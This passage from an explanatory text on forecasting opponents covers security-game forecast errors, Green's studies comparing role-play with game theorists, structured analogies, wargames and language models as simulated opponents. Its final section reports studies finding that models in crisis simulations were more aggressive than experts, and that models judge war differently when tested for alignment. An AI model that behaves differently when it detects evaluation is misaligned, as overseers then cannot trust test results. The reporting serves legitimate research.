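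Suppose a ranger protects nine areas from a poacher. One area is worth 3 and the others are worth 1. The ranger loses an area's value if the poacher goes there when it is unpatrolled, and gains that value if it is patrolled. If the ranger forecasts that every area is worth 1, the ranger spreads patrols evenly, so each area has a patrol one ninth of the time. The poacher goes to the area worth 3, and the ranger's average loss is 3 × (8/9 − 1/9), or 2.33. If the ranger instead forecasts that this area is worth 9 and the others nothing, the ranger spends more than half the time there. The poacher then goes to an area worth 1, where the ranger loses at most 1. The second forecast is wrong about more areas and by larger amounts, but it leads to a smaller loss because it correctly identifies the area that most needs protection.

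A ranger who knew the true values would lose only 0.79, so accurate knowledge still helps. But the example shows that average error is a poor measure of how useful a forecast is, because only some errors change the opponent's best response, and those are the ones a planner needs to avoid. Handina and colleagues also proved that, in a broad class of games, the share of plans close to a point where the opponent would switch responses doesn't shrink to zero as the number of options grows, so small errors can matter even in large games.

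They tested the idea with location data from 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, Namibia, and passenger numbers from 123 Manhattan subway stations. One method trained a model only to predict accurately. Another alternated between improving the predictions and improving the defender's results, and kept a new version only if it did better against a simulated attacker.

| | Average prediction error | Defender's average payoff |
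|---|---|---|
| Elephants, trained for accuracy | 0.11 | −0.83 |
| Elephants, trained for both | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| Subway, trained for accuracy | 0.41 | −13.6 |
| Subway, trained for both | 0.74 | −12.6 |

In the elephant test, the prediction error quadrupled, but the defender's loss fell by about 80%. The improvement in the subway test was only about 8%. The attackers in both tests were simulated, knew the true values and always chose their best response. A model trained against such attackers could do worse against real poachers who behave differently.

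Handina and colleagues also found that a player can do better with a false prediction than with a true one. In their example, the player uses the strategy that would be in equilibrium if both sides moved at the same time. The false prediction leads the player to a different strategy, and the opponent's reply to it happens to be more favourable. A firm that overestimated demand might gain in this way if it built a larger factory and its rival cut back. A leader who commits to a single plan and knows how the follower will reply can't gain from a mistake, because that leader could already choose any plan the mistake would have produced.

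Changing plans midway can have a similar effect. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, studied a leader that announces a plan, revises its beliefs about the follower partway through and announces a new one. Their example is a delivery robot that must guess how people will move around it. Even a leader that knew the follower's true responses from the start could do worse than one that began with false beliefs. The correct plan may bring early losses in exchange for later gains, and the leader may abandon it before those gains arrive. This happened often enough to matter in simulations of robots avoiding collisions.

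A planner can't use either result to choose a useful mistake without already knowing the truth. The practical lesson is to test the whole process, from forecast to plan to response, and not only the forecast. This also complicates the use of signposts, because a plan that the planner expects to revise must make sense until then.

### Payoffs that nobody knows

A sceptic may object that all these models need numbers that don't exist, such as exactly how much more a terrorist values one city than another. A calculation based on invented figures may only make a guess look scientific.

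The objection is strong against a single precise answer, but planners who do without a model still make assumptions. A government that puts its whole budget into one port is acting as if attackers will keep wanting to strike there, and one that gives every state the same minimum is acting as if risk hardly matters. A model at least makes these assumptions visible, so that other people can challenge them and planners can check whether a different assumption would change the decision. Often the decision stays the same. In the example with two ports, the choice is the same for any probability of no research between 38% and 100%, provided that research on B is the only alternative.

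Planners can also learn about an opponent's aims from repeated encounters, though an opponent who expects this may try to mislead them. Economists have proved that when a patient customer always values a product the same, a shop earns no more by adjusting its prices to what it learns about the customer than by always charging the best single price. This is because the customer can refuse a price they would otherwise accept in order to get a lower one later.

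*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) finds that this pricing problem is an exception. The paper proves that, in leader–follower games with randomly generated payoffs, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. This holds even if the follower looks ahead and tries to hide its type. However, the leader has to know the possible types and how likely each is, and commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. The follower's aims also have to stay the same.

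A park ranger who deals with the same poachers every week, or a city that adjusts road tolls, may come close to meeting these conditions. A government that faces a major terrorist attack once a decade, by a different group each time, does not. It has few chances to correct a wrong estimate of what attackers want, so it has more reason to choose defences that work against a wide range of aims, even if they are not the best against any one of them.

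## Role-play, wargames and simulated opponents

A planner who can't put numbers on an opponent's aims can ask people to play the opponent instead. In *role-play forecasting*, people take the parts of those in a conflict and act it out, and the planner uses their decision as a forecast. A *wargame* is usually a longer exercise in which opposing teams take turns moving, and rules or umpires determine the result of each move. A *red team* takes the opponent's side to look for weaknesses in a plan, as the Coast Guard team in Boston did when it judged the new patrols.

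### Eight conflicts in disguise

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role-play with game theory and ordinary judgement. The forecasters read short descriptions of real conflicts, most with the names changed, and picked the decision they expected from a list. Green then checked their choices against what had happened.

In one conflict, nurses had gone on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given to intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, five students played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They each read their own role and then the description of the conflict, put on name badges and met in character. If the two sides couldn't agree within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Most groups finished within an hour and then chose the outcome on the list that matched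 their decision. Of 22 groups, 18 reached the same outcome as the real negotiators.

Other students read the same material and made a forecast without role-playing. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and told them he was testing how well game theory predicts real conflicts.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which only one side was present. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

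| Conflict | Picking at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Student role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
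| Managers disagree about investing in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists were no more accurate than the students who used their own judgement, and in four of the eight conflicts they did worse than chance. People tend to expect game theorists to do better. When Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and conflict specialists to estimate each method's accuracy before hearing talks on the subject, the median answers were 30% for novices' judgement, 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

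A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time, but the most common answer across all the role-plays of a conflict was right in seven cases out of eight. In the takeover battle, for instance, the real outcome was the most common answer even though only four groups in ten reached it. The exception was the artists' protest, where the most common answer was only similar to the real decision. More runs would probably not have helped there, because the groups tended to make the same mistake.

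Repeating a role-play costs much less than setting one up. Green estimated that an expert needs about 40 hours to write a good description of a conflict, and that each role-play by students costs about as much as one more hour of the expert's time. Running ten role-plays instead of one therefore raises the total cost from the equivalent of 41 expert hours to 50.

The advantage of role-play seems to depend on having someone to interact with. In the conflict that Green later dropped, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers. Game theorists forecast the decision correctly 84% of the time, role-players 76% and people using their own judgement 34%. Role-play is therefore probably better suited to forecasting the response of a union or a rival government than that of millions of motorists. Planners can usually estimate how motorists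 will respond to a fuel tax from a price elasticity.

### What interaction adds

People trying to predict what an opponent will do are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation before making a forecast. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who took the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time.

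One possible reason is that even a short conflict can go in many directions. If two sides speak in turn and have three plausible replies at every turn, four turns can produce 81 different exchanges. Somebody thinking alone has to imagine how each reply will change the next one, while role-players only have to respond to what another person has just said.

Taking a side also changes how people read the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants read identical material about a legal dispute. Half expected to represent the complainant and half the defendant, and the two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgement. The real parties to a dispute probably have this bias, so role-players who share it may be more realistic than a neutral forecaster who tries to avoid it.

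The forecasting researcher George Wright offered another explanation, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about his commentary on Green's first paper. Most people have some experience of conflict, but they may not see how that experience applies to an unfamiliar dispute until they act it out.

The role-thinking experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it changed two things at once. People who only thought about the roles had to consider every party, while each role-player took a single role and also met the others. Adding a group of people who each took one role but never met would help separate the two effects.

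### Forecasting from similar cases

Experts can forecast better, even without interacting, if they work through past cases systematically. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to list as many similar conflicts as they could, note how each was like and unlike the one in question, rate its similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the listed decisions. The researchers used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, so the experts didn't make the final judgement.

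Experts using this method were right 46% of the time on the same eight conflicts, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Those who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, about as often as student role-players.

The evidence for analogies is weaker than that for role-play. Green and Armstrong didn't randomly assign experts to use analogies or unaided judgement, and they counted experts who couldn't think of a similar case in the unaided group. They argued that this favoured unaided judgement, since these experts were slightly more accurate than the others in that group. The 60% figure also describes people who knew a lot about similar conflicts and might have done well with any method.

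Listing several cases guards against stopping at the first convenient one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the example of Milford Haven in Britain, which had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a similar experience with a team designing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months, but it took them eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked the most experienced member about comparable projects. The member recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

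### Was it a fair test of game theory?

The most serious objection among several replies to Green's 2002 paper is that he tested game theorists rather than game theory. To build a game-theoretic model, a theorist needs to know what each side can do and how much it values each result (its payoffs). Green's descriptions of the conflicts were at most about two pages long and gave no payoffs. Role-players could improvise whatever was missing. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting decisions in individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

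Green replied that everybody had the same material and that it was a fair sample of what someone could find out during a conflict. Of the 90 game theorists who explained why they wouldn't take part, 72 said they were too busy and only four said they lacked information. Those who took part spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Those who spent longer or had more years of experience were no more accurate.

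But few of them seem to have used much game theory. Green asked five economics students to read the game theorists' notes on how they had reached their answers and to score, from 0 to 10, how far they had applied game theory. The average was 2.2. Forecasts whose notes showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time and the rest 33%, although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Green accepted that he had not tested formal models. His results are good evidence against emailing a game theorist for a quick opinion, but not much evidence about how well a team would do if it spent weeks estimating an opponent's aims, as in adversarial risk analysis.

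Other critics suggested that Green had chosen the wrong conflicts, so he picked the three new ones to resemble those that game theorists had tried to predict in published work, such as disputes over a shared resource. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on these, but the role-players' accuracy was 63%.

Eight conflicts are still a small sample, but if role-players and game theorists were equally good, the chance of role-players winning all eight would be only 1 in 256. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary defending the 2002 study, Armstrong (2002) also left out each of the interactive conflicts in turn and found that role-play always had at least 42% fewer errors than the game theorists. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't show that the conflicts are typical, because Green used cases he could easily get information about.

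The list of answers may be a bigger problem for anyone using the method. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list after they knew what had happened. A planner has to write it beforehand and may leave out what the opponent will do. The list also made some forecasts look worse than they were, because a near miss counted as an error. When five people rated the usefulness of each option from 0 to 10, role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and game theorists' averaged 4.3, hardly better than the 4.1 for random choices.

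According to the same blog post, the economist Gary Bolton objected that designing a role-play requires game theory. Someone does have to decide who the parties are and what they want, and a mistake there will affect every run. But the designers of these role-plays worked mainly from news reports, case histories and interviews, which suggests that formal training isn't essential.

Erev, Roth and colleagues, some of whom had commented on Green's paper, argued in 2007 that conventional experiments are better suited to showing that a theory is false than to showing whether it is a useful approximation. That criticism applies more to laboratory tests of equilibrium than to Green's work, because he asked how often each method gives a manager the right answer.

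Independent replication would do more to settle the matter. Armstrong and his colleagues had produced 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 paper. With the editor's permission, Armstrong also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green reasonably answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Green and Armstrong also conducted the later studies of analogies and role thinking, and the analogy study used the same eight conflicts. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Armstrong asked them to suggest real conflicts for further tests, but said that nobody had answered.

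### Finding responses nobody had listed

A wargame can reveal responses that planners have missed, because its players don't have to choose from a list. Green quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1961 that straightforward analysis won't map all the routes a conflict might take, but that games do generate these complexities.

If one red team in ten would think of smuggling a weapon into a stadium in a caterer's van, a single game has a 10% chance of revealing the tactic. Ten games with different teams have a 65% chance, and 20 games have an 88% chance. Even a single game can be useful, because once one team has tried the tactic, the planner can work out how much damage it would do and whether to guard against it.

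A single game is much less useful as a forecast. If the red team uses the van, that shows only that one group found the idea attractive under that game's rules. Another team might have gone over the fence, and a different umpire might have ruled that the guards would search the van. Green's role-plays could serve as forecasts because he ran most of them at least ten times, with different people, and compared the results with real decisions.

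Repeated runs can also reveal a risk even when they don't change the most likely outcome. Armstrong describes negotiations over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the talks would end with the contract being cancelled at 12%, while role-play put it at 42%. Under both methods, an agreement was the more likely outcome, but the contract was cancelled.

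Suppose cancellation would have cost one side $100,000, and it could have protected itself completely for $20,000. The protection isn't worth buying if the chance of cancellation is 12%, because the expected loss is only $12,000, but it is worth buying at 42%, when the expected loss is $42,000. The difference between the two figures could therefore have changed a decision, although one negotiation can't show that 42% was right.

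### Warnings that people ignored

Planners must also be willing to believe an unwelcome result. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining state-owned electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new market would behave, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently in the simulations from how they thought companies should and would behave that they ignored the results. They then tried game theory, but a senior manager later told Green that it was no help at all. He said the role-play "had already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it.

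This case suggests that people can keep neglecting competitors' reactions even after seeing them clearly demonstrated. The executives had even produced the reactions themselves, but trusted their earlier beliefs more. However, the case rests on one manager's recollection, and Green doesn't report what the simulations predicted.

A more famous warning, against the strategy of bombing North Vietnam, came from a game that senior American officers played. The government went ahead with the bombing anyway. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) takes this story from the journalist David Halberstam.

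Such stories make wargames look more reliable than they are, because people remember games that correctly predicted a disaster but have little reason to write about false alarms. To find out how often the warnings are right, an organisation would have to record every game's predictions and compare them with later events.

### Language models as opponents

Recruiting people for role-plays takes time. Green's 105 role-plays of eight conflicts needed 492 participants (Green 2003, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*). An AI language model can play every side of a conflict thousands of times at little cost, but the runs are useful for forecasting only if the model behaves as the real opponent would.

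So far, language models match people poorly in important respects. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared the two in strategic games. Every study found at least one measurable difference, though two groups of people would probably differ on something too. GPT-3.5 bargained much as people do, while its successor GPT-4 was "hyper-rational". In another study, models did well in games that reward self-interest and worse than people in a game that requires two players to coordinate.

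More capable models may be worse stand-ins for people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes recent findings that they reason towards the equilibrium and away from what people do. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, for example, a model that picks the equilibrium, 0, would do badly against real students.

Teo tested whether changing the models' settings could correct this. The changes restored some of the variety in human choices, but not the reasoning that produces it. When Teo varied how many rounds a game would last, the models seemed to recall a depth of reasoning that suited that general type of game instead of working it out for the specific game. A planner who tuned such a model to match past human choices would have little reason to trust it in a new situation, which is the problem Lucas found with economic models.

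*General Social Agents* (2025) takes the more promising approach of building a theory of human behaviour into the model's instructions. Its test begins with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 units. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

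The researchers instructed the models to reason to different depths and adjusted the mix of depths to match people's choices in the original game. They checked this mix on known variants, then used it to predict how newly recruited people would play games with different numbers. This is a much better test than matching old data, because neither the researchers nor the models could have seen the answers. But the new games closely resemble the original, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work for something as different as a trade war.

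The choice of model also affects how aggressive the simulated opponent is. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoners' dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The newer models in the nuclear crises behaved much as these had. A planner who uses only one model may therefore mistake that model's tendencies for the opponent's.

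Telling a model whom to imitate may not be enough. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their decisions with the framing of the scenario, and didn't adjust meaningfully to different opponents. Those models are now old, but *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also gives reason for caution, reporting that models' strategic behaviour is highly sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, which is a further complication because a wargame can easily look like a test.

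Mixing people and models in one game creates another difficulty, because people respond to the kind of opponent they face. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites an experiment in which people in a number-guessing game chose significantly lower numbers, closer to the equilibrium, when they played against language models. Human players in a wargame might likewise act differently if they knew a model was running the other side.

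Running a model thousands of times doesn't solve these problems. It averages out the luck of a single run, but if the model is too aggressive, every run will share that fault, much as most of Green's groups made the same mistake about the artists. For now, language models are probably more useful for suggesting responses than for estimating how likely each one is. A planner can easily discard a far-fetched suggestion, but may put a wrong probability straight into the plan.

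Most of these comparisons use laboratory games, whereas Green checked forecasts against what real parties decided. Researchers could give his disguised conflicts to language models, but the models may have read about them during training. Green excluded people who recognised a conflict, and it is harder to tell when a model has. A better test would use undecided conflicts, with the list of possible decisions and all the forecasts recorded in advance. People could play the same roles at the same time, which would also provide new evidence on whether role-players are right 62% of the time.
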